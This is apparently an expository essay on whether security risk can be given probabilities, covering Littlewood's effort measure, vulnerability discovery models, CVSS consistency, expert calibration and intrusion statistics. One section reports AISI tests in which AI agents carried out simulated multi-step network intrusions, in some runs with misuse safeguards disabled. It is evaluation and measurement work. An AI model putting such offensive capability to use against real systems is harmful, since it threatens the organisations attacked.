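### Why a program that never wears out can have a failure rate

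The statistician Bev Littlewood (1996) calls software "pure design" in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*. All its failures therefore come from systematic faults. Nobody knows which inputs will make the program fail or when those inputs will arrive, so the time of the next failure is uncertain and can have a probability, even though the machine itself is deterministic.

Suppose a program accepts any of 2³² numbers, about 4.3 billion, and fails on exactly one of them. If it receives a million random inputs a day, it fails about once in 12 years. If it receives a thousand a day, the same fault causes a failure about once in 12,000 years. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in use, so Littlewood warns that it can be misleading to talk of "the" reliability of a program.

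If every input has the same small chance of causing a failure, independently of the others, then the probability of getting through a time t without failure is approximately e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. This is the exponential distribution, and such failures form a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) note in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* that the result also holds when some inputs are riskier than others and successive inputs depend on each other to a limited extent, as long as the chance of failure does not drift over time.

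Engineers have applied this reasoning to safety-critical systems. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain originally had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. When people doubted that this could be demonstrated, a new analysis of the whole plant showed that once in 1,000 would be enough. Testers can support the weaker figure with 95% confidence by running about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure. The flight controls of the Airbus A320 have to fail less than once in a billion hours, which by the same calculation would require three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood concludes that engineers can measure modest levels of software reliability but not extreme ones.

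### When somebody chooses the input

An attacker who knows the bad number sends it first. The expected wait then falls from twelve years to the time it takes to connect, even though the code and the behavior of ordinary users have not changed. The twelve-year figure was correct only for ordinary users.

Even an attacker who knows nothing about the flaw can get around the limit of a million tries a day by testing inputs on a private copy of the program. If the copy handles a million inputs a second, the attacker can try all 2³² numbers in 72 minutes and then send the live system only the one that works.

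Andy Ozment observes in his 2007 workshop paper, *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, that many vulnerabilities require deliberately abnormal data, which lie outside a normal operational profile. Developers also think less about rare operations than about common ones, and testers who follow the profile find most of the faults in the common operations and leave the rest. Testing that produces a valid failure rate is therefore least effective in the parts of a program where attackers are most likely to look.

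Two years earlier, Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, had defended using reliability models anyway, arguing that over a long period and many environments the operational profile can be assumed to include every possible input. The input that triggers a vulnerability then has some probability of arriving, but the exponential formula also requires that probability to stay the same from year to year, which Ozment's argument doesn't establish.

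### One flaw in every copy

Shared faults also undermine backups. Suppose a plant has two redundant controllers, each with a 0.001 probability of being breached in a year. If the breaches are independent, the probability that both are breached is 0.000001. If the controllers run the same software and one exploit works on both, the probability is 0.001, and the second controller adds no protection.

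Safety engineers know this problem as common-cause failure, and the flooded basement that disabled both the generator and the pump was an example. They often correct for it with a factor β, the share of a component's failures that also take out its twin. If p is the yearly probability of failure of each one, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this comes to about 0.00005, fifty times the figure for independent failures. Engineers choose β from experience with shared causes such as heat, water and bad maintenance, and they can lower it by putting the two components in separate rooms.

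The correction does not fix an estimate of security risk. Putting the controllers in separate rooms does not protect them from an exploit that arrives over the network, so β may be close to 1 if they run identical software. It may be lower if the attacker has some reason to breach only one controller, but then it depends on the attacker's plans and is not a stable property of the equipment. And β only adjusts p, which the analyst already could not justify.

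Another remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the two controllers. Littlewood reports that in experiments such programs did not fail independently, and describes a model by Eckhardt and Lee that explains this by some inputs being difficult for everybody. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each program fails on a tenth of these and on nothing else. Each then fails on 0.001 of all inputs. Both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all inputs, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. An attacker who can recognise the difficult inputs will send only those, and one in a hundred will defeat both programs.

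In the best-known warning about shared flaws, *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers a monoculture, like a region that grows a single crop. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They called redundancy a cheap and proven defence against random faults, but rightly noted that extra computers with the same vulnerability don't help if an attack can reach them all. They wanted governments to promote a mix of systems. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the paper, had campaigned against Microsoft during the antitrust case, but stated that the seven security specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

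Diversity can also increase risk. If the two controllers run different software with unrelated flaws, the chance that both are breached falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, but the chance that at least one is breached doubles to about 0.002. Diversity therefore helps if the plant can run on one controller, but hurts if both hold the same secret, because breaching either one exposes it.

Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. If an attacker sent a program text containing a certain pattern and the program recorded it, Log4j could fetch code from a computer of the attacker's choice and run it. Ordinary users have no reason to type such a pattern, so years of normal use could not reveal how often the component would fail under attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the event, noted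 that developers had built Log4j into millions of systems. According to HSToday, these included products that control industrial equipment. A company that bought from five suppliers to spread its risk could have received the same flaw from all of them.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that the board expected the flaw to persist for years or even decades. One federal department spent 33,000 hours dealing with it, yet attackers exploited it less than experts had predicted. Every vulnerable copy contained the same mistake, but whether a particular copy was breached depended on who attacked it and how quickly its owner responded. An analyst who assumed that every vulnerable copy would be breached would have overestimated the damage.

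### Measuring effort instead of time

In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues looked for a measure to replace failures per year. Their paper remains one of the most careful attempts to apply reliability theory to security. They set aside accidental breaches, which ordinary reliability methods can handle, and concentrated on deliberate ones.

A system that nobody attacks can run for decades without a deliberate breach, so its age reveals little about its strength. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the effort an attacker spends, including money, time and skill. Effort also covers things that running time misses, such as practice on another copy of the system, or a bribe, which takes no time but is more likely to work if it is larger. If E is the effort spent before the next breach, the security function is

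R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. The hazard rate is h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, the effort needed for a breach. This rate is the chance of a breach per extra unit of effort, given that all effort so far has failed.

In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant λ and R(e) = e^(−λe), just as with random inputs. Suppose λ is 0.01 per day of skilled work, so that a breach takes 100 days of work on average. A student who gives up after two days has a 2% chance of getting in. An intelligence service that spends 500 days has a more than 99% chance.

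Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the hazard rate would be constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the rate should fall as they move on to weaker ones. They also learn from failure, which should make it rise. For example, someone guessing among 1,000 passwords without repetition has a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first guess, but 1 in 100 after 900 failures. The list of failed guesses has a market value, because another attacker could start from it. The two effects might cancel out and leave the exponential formula roughly right, but nobody knew whether they did. R(e) might also never fall to zero, because some attacks might fail however much effort the attacker put in.

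The naive formula can also overstate the danger from many attackers. It assigns the same danger to a hundred people who try for one day each as to one person who tries for a hundred days. If all hundred start with the same few standard tricks, most of their effort is duplicated, and the single persistent attacker is more dangerous.

The owner and the attacker will also assign different probabilities to the same breach, and neither is mistaken, because each lacks different information. At best, the owner knows how the system responds to every attack but not which attacks will come, while the attacker knows only which attacks will come. The owner may also miss some breaches. Littlewood and colleagues imagine an all-seeing observer who records every breach during a security test, and suggest that an owner who proves too optimistic compared with this observer should also adjust later estimates.

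They also expected that security would never have the fixed operational profile that reliability engineers rely on. Attackers invent methods that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start, so an attack with practically zero probability can become likely as they learn. Attackers also abandon methods that no longer look promising. Reliability engineers can in principle list every input in advance, but it isn't clear that anyone could list every attack.

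Littlewood and colleagues still favoured probability, interpreted as a degree of belief, which they considered no less scientific than a long-run frequency. They argued that a system owner surprised by a new attack is in much the same position as an engineer surprised by an input from nature that nobody foresaw. They took the differences between security and reliability as a reason to be "wary of the details" and to collect evidence, starting with systems that need only modest security, where researchers could observe enough breaches. Some of them were already running a pilot experiment with recruited attackers.

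Measuring effort is an improvement because it separates the strength of the system from the behaviour of its attackers. In the product formula, it replaces the single vulnerability figure with a curve. But an owner who wants the chance of a breach this year also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend, and Littlewood and colleagues left that question aside because the answer is hard to obtain and varies with the environment. In the example above, the chance is 2% or 99% depending on who attacks. The curve can also shift when somebody publishes an exploit or when better tools, now including AI systems, make flaws easier to find. To draw the curve, an analyst needs a unit of effort that can measure both a bribe and a month of programming.

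### Testing whether discoveries are independent

Researchers have more often modelled the dates on which people report vulnerabilities, which are easier to observe. Statistical models of these reports are called vulnerability discovery models, and they are usually borrowed from software testing. Most assume that discoveries are independent and that the code stays the same, and they need a measure of how hard people are searching. Ozment found that most published work had not satisfied all of these assumptions, and knew of no database that recorded how much effort each discovery had taken.

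Ozment's own data came from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security and keep a public record of every change. For version 2.2, the 2005 paper covered 54 months and 79 vulnerabilities. None of seven standard reliability models fitted these data. Ozment then merged discoveries that clearly belonged together, such as several similar flaws fixed by one patch, leaving 68 vulnerabilities. Three models fitted the merged data, and the most accurate one gave an estimate that 58% of the flaws had been found and that the next would be found in about 42 days. However, a separate test did not establish that the rate of discovery was falling, and using these models requires assuming that it eventually does.

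*Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (Ozment, 2007), a larger study, tested independence directly. Ozment ordered eight years of OpenBSD discoveries by date and checked whether flaws of the same type came in runs, for example whether people found more buffer overflows after the first than chance would suggest. Even though Ozment had already merged the obviously related discoveries, six of the 16 types that the test could handle were not independent at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about one. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because three of the six types had only four or five discoveries each, and buffer overflows, the largest type with 50, did not cluster. But Ozment cites stronger results from Gopalakrishna and Spafford for five other products, where 24 cases were dependent, 8 independent and 8 unclear.

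Clustering is easy to explain because programmers often repeat their mistakes, and someone who finds a new kind of flaw has good reason to look for more of the same. Ozment also found strong anecdotal evidence that people working separately discover the same vulnerability, which supports Littlewood and colleagues' suspicion that different attackers' efforts overlap.

Modelling is still possible despite this dependence. Two of the seven models fitted the merged data in the longer study, but the model that had been most accurate in 2005 no longer fitted. More recently, Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues, in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, have tried to account for the different things testers do to find flaws. Better models of this kind can help a software company plan its patches, but they can't give an owner's chance of a break-in,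 because most people who report a flaw to the manufacturer aren't using it to attack anyone.

### Why a proof or a clean record is not a guarantee

If software faults are systematic, a developer could in principle remove them all and prove that none remain. In *Guarantees in Security*, Marcel Böhme (2024) gives nine reasons why this does not produce a guarantee. They concern the difficulty of defining "secure", the differences between a real system and any model of it, and the people and tools that everyone has to trust.

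In 2013, for example, researchers proved in 200,000 lines that the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, kept confidential information from leaking. Four years later, an attack called Spectre showed that a program could infer secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing. The proof contained no error, but it concerned the program, and the leak came from the hardware. In another case, researchers identified nine assumptions behind the proofs for two secure chip designs and found a way to attack the designs through each assumption.

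Böhme also argues that security depends on incentives. A system may appear secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it. In 2024 one contestant in a hacking competition broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, and until then billions of people had been using browsers with those flaws. Three thousand realistic demands without a failure are good evidence that a reactor's shutdown software is reliable, because each demand tests it, whereas three thousand days without a breach may include no serious attack.

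Böhme concludes that people should assume every sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. Developers should keep looking for attacks that get past their defences, and each time they find one, they should fix both the software and the method that missed the flaw. Böhme still counts formally verified software among the most secure, and machine-checked proofs do eliminate whole classes of mistakes. Even if every large system has a flaw, it is still useful to measure how much effort it takes to find and use one, which is what R(e) was meant to describe.

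### Counting failures across many designs

A systematic fault can still have a probability. Repeated trials won't change whether a particular cryptosystem is weak, but someone choosing among many cryptosystems can ask how often such designs fail. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein studied this question for the 69 designs that NIST accepted in 2017 into its competition for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. Bernstein counted a design as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, a widely used cipher that served as the minimum standard.

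| Group of designs | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|
| All designs submitted | 33 of 69 (48%) |
| Designs still unbroken after the first round | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Submitted designs that NIST kept for the second round | 10 of 28 (36%) |

These are minimum figures, because Bernstein treated every doubtful case as unbroken. If each design had only a 10% chance of failing, 10 or more of 28 would fail about once in 4,000 tries. NIST also kept 10 of the 12 designs that later failed, but only 18 of the 36 that survived. Bernstein put the chance of this happening under blind selection below 1%, and suggested that NIST may have favoured fast designs, which may be less secure.

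Bernstein warned that these tests treat the failures as independent, which they were not. Four of the selected designs used related mathematics and failed at the same time. A simpler test, which takes the 12 failures as given and counts each design separately, puts the chance of blind selection doing so badly at about 4%. If those four designs count as one, and so do two close relatives that a single attack broke, then 6 of 24 selected designs failed and 2 of 20 rejected ones. Blind selection would do at least that badly about 19% of the time, so the evidence against NIST's judgment largely disappears. The finding that more than 10% of the selected designs would fail still holds, because at a 10% failure rate the chance of 6 or more failures among 24 is only about 3%.

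Given the count, a bank considering a new cryptosystem has reason to expect a substantial risk of failure, even if the design has survived a round of public review. The count doesn't show when a particular design will fail or whether anyone will attack the bank.

### How safety standards manage without a rate

IEC 61508, the main general standard for safety-related control systems, does not require engineers to estimate how often systematic faults in software cause failures. It requires them to calculate a failure rate for random hardware failures and compare it with a target, but for systematic faults it prescribes methods of design, review and testing that become stricter as the consequences of failure become more serious. This weakens the case for extending PRA to IT security, because an analyst who assigns a yearly probability to the exploitation of an unknown software flaw is attempting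 something that safety engineers commonly avoid even when there is no attacker.

Littlewood is not satisfied with this solution either, because he thinks arguments from the quality of the development process will probably remain weak even when there is good evidence that the recommended methods work. In 1996 such evidence was still lacking. Littlewood and colleagues had the same complaint about the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 scheme for grading secure computers. A higher grade meant that developers had built in more safeguards, but nobody could infer from it how much effort a breach would take, or even be sure that the system was harder to breach than one with a lower grade.

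## Controlled experiments with attackers and with risk assessors

Researchers can measure how much effort a breach takes by recruiting attackers and timing them. A group from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and City University in London, including Littlewood, tried this in February 1993 and knew of no earlier attempt. Later researchers repeated the exercise with other students and, recently, with AI agents. Other experiments have tested risk assessors, who have to estimate a likelihood when nobody has measured one.

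### Students attack a university network

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which final-year computer engineering students attacked an ordinary Unix system of 22 workstations and a file server. The researchers planted no flaws in the system, and other people kept using it during the experiment. The attackers also worked with computers in their spare time, and each had a normal user account. They were not allowed to damage the system or help each other, and the most successful would win a prize. The administrator was told to behave as usual.

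Students first described their education and experience. To record their effort, they filled in a report for every attack in three parts, before, during and after the attempt, giving the hours they had worked, the computer time they had used and what they hoped to gain. They filled in another form for each breach. Software also logged more than 73,000 commands that the attackers ran.

Thirteen of the 22 people who came to the briefing took part. In seven weeks they submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first days. About two-thirds of the methods were standard, meaning the students already knew the weakness or used existing software. All nine students who tried one well-known method succeeded, and seven of them then took control of the whole system. The administrator took only one action that was definitely a response to an attack.

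The effort data were much less satisfactory. Some students counted the time they spent planning, while others counted only their time at the keyboard. Some ran programs on many machines at once, or used tools that somebody else had spent months writing, and Olovsson and colleagues had no clear way to add these to hours of work. The students also disagreed about what counted as a breach. The pilot therefore failed to produce the single measure of effort that the theory needs, though its organisers had expected deficient data and mainly wanted to learn how to run a better experiment.

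Motivation was also a problem. Several students were disappointed that breaking in was so easy and stopped once they controlled the server. Their reports show how long an easy attack takes, but not how long the students would have needed if it had failed.

### A constant rate for routine attacks

Chalmers later turned the exercise into a course project. The students began with no special security knowledge and were expected to spend 40 to 80 hours over about four weeks carrying out as many intrusions as they could and reporting the effort behind each (Jonsson and Janczewski, 1997, *A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments*). *On the modelling of preventive security* (Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) describes a similar experiment on a network of personal computers.

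This work led to the hypothesis, in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997), that attacker behavior has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still finding their way around and rarely succeed. In the standard attack phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative attack phase, they have to invent new methods, and their chance of success falls. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997), attributes any breach during the learning phase to pure luck.

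In the standard phase, the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution, and the breaches were "statistically equivalent", so an analyst could treat them as draws from the same process. Under such a distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour does not depend on how long ago the students last succeeded.

Littlewood and colleagues had suspected that the rate might fall as attackers used up their best ideas, or rise as they learned from failure. The Chalmers result suggests that, for routine attacks, these effects were too weak to detect or roughly cancelled out. This supports using reliability models for such attacks, as Jonsson and Olovsson also concluded.

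The support is not very strong, though. Jonsson's doctoral thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), more cautiously calls an exponential distribution "not improbable". A statistical test of this type can reject the exponential distribution but can't prove it, and with a modest number of breaches, other distributions would probably have passed too.

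The students were also fairly alike. In a mixed group, the breach rate can fall over time even if each attacker's rate is constant. Suppose half the attackers need two hours per breach on average and the other half need twenty, each at a constant rate. At the start, the group's average rate is 0.275 breaches per hour of work. Nearly all of those who have not succeeded after ten hours are slow, and their average rate is only about 0.055. An owner who assumed that the initial rate still applied would overestimate it by a factor of five.

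Inventive attacks are a bigger problem. Few breaches occur in the innovative phase, so there is little data to fit a distribution to, and students with 40 to 80 hours to spend may not get far into it. The breach rate from the standard phase can't be used instead, because it doesn't hold once the known methods have run out. If students achieved one breach every five hours, an intelligence service that kept up their rate for 4,000 hours on the same system would achieve 800 breaches, which makes no sense. If the owner repairs every known weakness, the standard phase yields no breaches and only inventive attacks remain. The exponential model therefore works best for badly maintained systems, where owners have little need for a model to decide what to do.

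### AI agents as repeatable attackers

Students are awkward experimental subjects because they get bored, remember what worked last time and differ from one another. An AI agent can attack the same network many times from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier runs. Testers can also measure its effort automatically by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

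The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several simulated networks for such tests. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates people would need 20 hours to complete. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers group the steps into nine milestones so that they can measure progress even when an attack is unfinished, and they let each independent run use up to 100 million tokens.

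In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It failed to complete an attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. By May, a newer version of the model had completed both attacks in AISI's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

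AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that was 12 runs out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

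The last column below gives the range of underlying success rates that fit each result, at 95% confidence, if the runs are independent:

| Network | Model | Successful runs | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
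| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the results on Zero Energy, where one model never succeeded and two always did.

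These rates are close to the vulnerability term in the product formula. They show that this term can be a measured frequency even though the flaws are systematic, because the agent behaves differently from run to run. AISI also came close to producing the curve that Littlewood and colleagues wanted when it plotted the average number of steps each model completed against the tokens it had used. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens, so its three successes in ten are a rate for that limit, and an attacker who can use more tokens should expect to do better.

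The Zero Energy result also extends the evidence beyond the students' standard phase, because the models repeatedly found routes that nobody had laid out for them. So at least some attacks that require searching for a new route can have a stable success rate, provided that the attacker and the target stay the same.

Real attackers and targets vary. Twelve runs against one network average out the agent's luck but not the peculiarities of that network. A company with a different layout and different mistakes might be much easier or harder to break into, so AISI would have to test a representative sample of company networks to estimate a rate for companies in general. The rate also holds only for the attacker tested. An owner who had measured Zero Energy's vulnerability with GPT-5.6 Sol would have put it near zero, and repeating the measurement with a newer model would have put it near one,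 even though the network hadn't changed.

The test conditions also differ from real ones. On the earlier networks, the agent started with access, nobody was defending, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. For Zero Energy, the testers switched off the safeguards against misuse that the public versions of the models have.

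Alarms matter most when an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company, however, the first failure might alert the defenders and reduce the chances of the other nine attempts. Trying again also doesn't help an agent that fails for the same reason every time, such as a step it can't do at all.

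None of these tests measures the threat term, because in every run the testers told the agent to attack. The tests are better suited to comparing defences. A company could run the same agent against a copy of its network before and after a change and see whether the success rate drops. It would need to know that the agent resembles the attackers it worries about, but not how many attackers there are.

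### Two assessors, one flaw

Most organisations have no such measurements and ask a person for a rating. The rating that researchers have studied most is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of each software flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a formula calculates the score from the assessor's answers to eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much confidential data an attack would expose. CVSS measures severity, not likelihood, but half of its questions concern how hard a flaw is to exploit, and many organisations use the score to decide what to repair first.

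A single answer can change a flaw's severity rating. For example, anyone might be able to exploit a flaw over the network without an account or a victim's help, and gain full control of the affected component. Such a flaw scores 9.8 ("critical") if the assessor judges the attack complexity to be low, but 8.1 ("high") if the assessor judges the complexity to be high.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Julia Wunder, Andreas Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of vulnerability. The participants disagreed on several of the questions, even for the most widespread types. In a follow-up, 59 participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings from before. The second finding is more troubling, because differences in what people know or how they read the instructions explain much less when the same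 person gives both ratings.

Earlier work was more favourable. In *Can the Common Vulnerability Scoring System be Trusted?*, Pontus Johnson, Robert Lagerström and colleagues compared the scores in five leading vulnerability databases. They had no correct answers to check against, so they used a statistical model to infer the most probable ones from all five databases. They found the scores quite trustworthy, except on a few of the questions.

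The two results are compatible. People who maintain a database score flaws all day and develop shared habits, while an ordinary user may score them occasionally and from a short description. The databases were also public, so their staff could see each other's work and may have agreed partly because they copied it.

This disagreement is a concern for PRA because CVSS scoring should be comparatively easy. CVSS assessors rate the technical properties of a flaw that has already been found and described. An assessor who estimates the likelihood of an attack next year must also judge what people will do, usually with much vaguer definitions. Better definitions and more practice would probably make assessors agree more, but they could still all be wrong. Agreement shows only that a procedure is repeatable. Testing whether its ratings predict attacks requires comparing them with later events, as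 the developers of automated exploit forecasts do.

### Testing an expert's confidence

Experts are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. In a common test, the expert answers ten questions, such as when something was invented, each with a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. Untrained people usually give ranges that are far too narrow, and often only about half contain the answer. A well-calibrated person would get five or fewer right about once in 600 tests.

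Teodor Sommestad, Hannes Holm and Mathias Ekstedt (2012), in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, asked specialists how often such attacks would succeed in 24 scenarios with different protective measures. They combined the answers using a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which gives more weight to experts who do well on control questions with known answers. The estimates for attacks on servers ranged from 15% to 67%. Weighting is better than treating every expert alike, but it works only if experts who do well on the control questions are also better at estimating how often attacks succeed.

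The management consultant Douglas Hubbard is the best-known advocate of training security experts. In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), Hubbard and the security executive Richard Seiersen argue that assessors should practise on questions with known answers, then replace grades such as "moderate" with probabilities and ranges of loss. Hubbard says that after half a day of practice, the great majority of trainees are statistically indistinguishable from well-calibrated people.

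That standard is less demanding than it sounds, because someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 75% of the time will still include the right answer to eight or more questions out of ten in about half of all tests. Hubbard uses several rounds of questions, which helps, but the questions are mostly general knowledge. A person can learn to give wider ranges for the dates of inventions and still have no idea how often hospitals are attacked.

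Hubbard's main evidence that the skill carries over is a 1997 experiment described in the earlier book *How to Measure Anything*. Hubbard trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, which sold research on the IT industry, and gave them 20 predictions about the industry that would prove true or false by June of that year. Sixteen of Giga's clients, all chief information officers, received the same list but no training. The analysts' confidence closely matched their results, while the clients were overconfident.

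This is encouraging, and the predictions were about real events in a field close to security. However, the two groups differed in more than training, since the analysts made forecasts for a living and the clients did not. Predictions about events such as the release of a new processor can also draw on a public schedule, which attacks do not have.

Hubbard and Seiersen's own data is some of the strongest evidence against relying on uncorrected expert judgment. They asked 54 security experts to estimate probabilities for long lists of scenarios, with some scenarios repeated. In about a quarter of the repeats, the expert's two probabilities differed by more than ten percentage points. They propose fitting a statistical formula to each expert's answers and using it in place of the expert, which removes the random variation. The formula can't add knowledge the expert lacked, so if an expert is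 consistently wrong about attackers, the formula will be wrong in the same way.

Even good risk estimates may help little if managers don't use them rationally. In the thesis *Some Problems in Quantified Security*, Verendel (2010) argued that this could happen, drawing on behavioural economics experiments in which people did not always handle numerical information rationally. Verendel also surveyed many methods for quantifying security and found that a large number had no clear validation in real operating conditions.

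### Tetlock's experts and the tournaments that followed

Brown and Cox relied on Philip Tetlock's research to argue that experts' probabilities for terrorist attacks deserve little trust. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically forecast whether something, such as a country's defence spending, would stay the same, rise or fall. On average the experts did about as well as someone who gives every outcome the same probability, and simple rules that extended recent trends did better. Events that the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields.

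Within these averages, experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then studied whether people could learn to forecast well. Their Good Judgment Project entered a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events.

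The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, which makes its evidence better than Hubbard's. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues compared forecasters who had less than an hour of training with forecasters who had none. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Training improved scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. The project also found that forecasters did better in teams, and that the best individuals in one year usually remained very good in the next, which would be unlikely if they had just been lucky.

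Intelligence analysts, whose judgment Ezell and colleagues wanted to use, have also done better than Tetlock's first experts. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and their main fault was too little confidence. However, they chose what to forecast, and some of the questions were easy.

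These results show that good forecasters can put useful probabilities on what other people will decide. They beat chance on wars, elections and treaties, which depend on human choices, many of them made by governments with something to hide. Critics who cite only Tetlock's 2005 book leave out these later results.

The tournaments are still a poor model for IT security in some respects. Brown and Cox's attackers choose their targets by working out what the defender expects, whereas foreign governments did not choose their policies to defeat the forecasters. Most tournament questions also had a public answer within a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. A company may never find out that somebody broke in, and a railway that buys signalling equipment meant to last 25 years has to decide before it can check its forecast.

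Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 companies a 1% chance of a disastrous breach this year, and none has one. The result fits the forecast, but it would also occur about 5% of the time if the true chance were 3%. With only ten companies, a year without a disaster would provide almost no evidence about whether the expert was right.

The usual score, the Brier score, is also insensitive to the errors that matter most to a risk assessment. If the true annual probability of a breach is 1% and an expert says 0.1%, the expert's expected score is less than 1% worse than that of a forecaster who says 1%. But if the breach would cost $100 million, the expert's estimate of the expected loss is $100,000 a year instead of $1 million.

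## Field data on how intrusions, exploits and losses are distributed

A risk assessor has to deal with thousands of attackers and targets, and can't hold them fixed as an experimenter can. In large numbers, attacks on ordinary computers might still behave like failures of ordinary parts, which would justify modelling them as a Poisson process. Anyone with enough records can test this model. The time until the next intrusion should be exponentially distributed, so a computer that has stayed clean for a year is no safer than one installed yesterday. The number of intrusions per computer should vary only moderately, with a variance equal to its mean.

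If these assumptions hold, an analyst needs only the average rate. Suppose 1,000 computers suffer 100 intrusions a year. Each computer then has a 9.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of at least one intrusion in the coming year, and only about five of the thousand should suffer two or more.

### Intrusions on 260,000 computers

Hannes Holm (2014) tested the Poisson model in *A large-scale study of the time required to compromise a computer system*, using all the intrusions that malware alerts revealed on more than 260,000 computers in one organisation over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted significantly better than a Poisson process, both for the number of intrusions and for the time between them. (A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the bell curve, so most values are modest and a few are very large.) A Pareto distribution fitted the time until a computer's first intrusion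 best. In this distribution, the chance of going longer than t without an intrusion is (x/t)^α, where x is the shortest possible time and α sets how quickly the chance falls.

A log-normal count means that a few computers have far more intrusions than the rest. In an extreme version of the example, all 100 intrusions happen on 20 computers, five on each. The average rate is still correct, and so is a clean-up budget based on it. But the chance that a randomly chosen computer has an intrusion is 2% instead of 9.5%, and the owner could solve the problem by finding those 20 computers.

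The Pareto result means that a computer's risk of intrusion falls the longer it stays clean. With x = 1 month and α = 1, half the computers suffer an intrusion within two months, but one in twelve is still clean after a year, and half of those are still clean after two years. An exponential distribution with the same two-month median would leave only one in 64 clean after a year. An analyst who extrapolated from the early months would therefore greatly overestimate the risk to the computers that are still clean.

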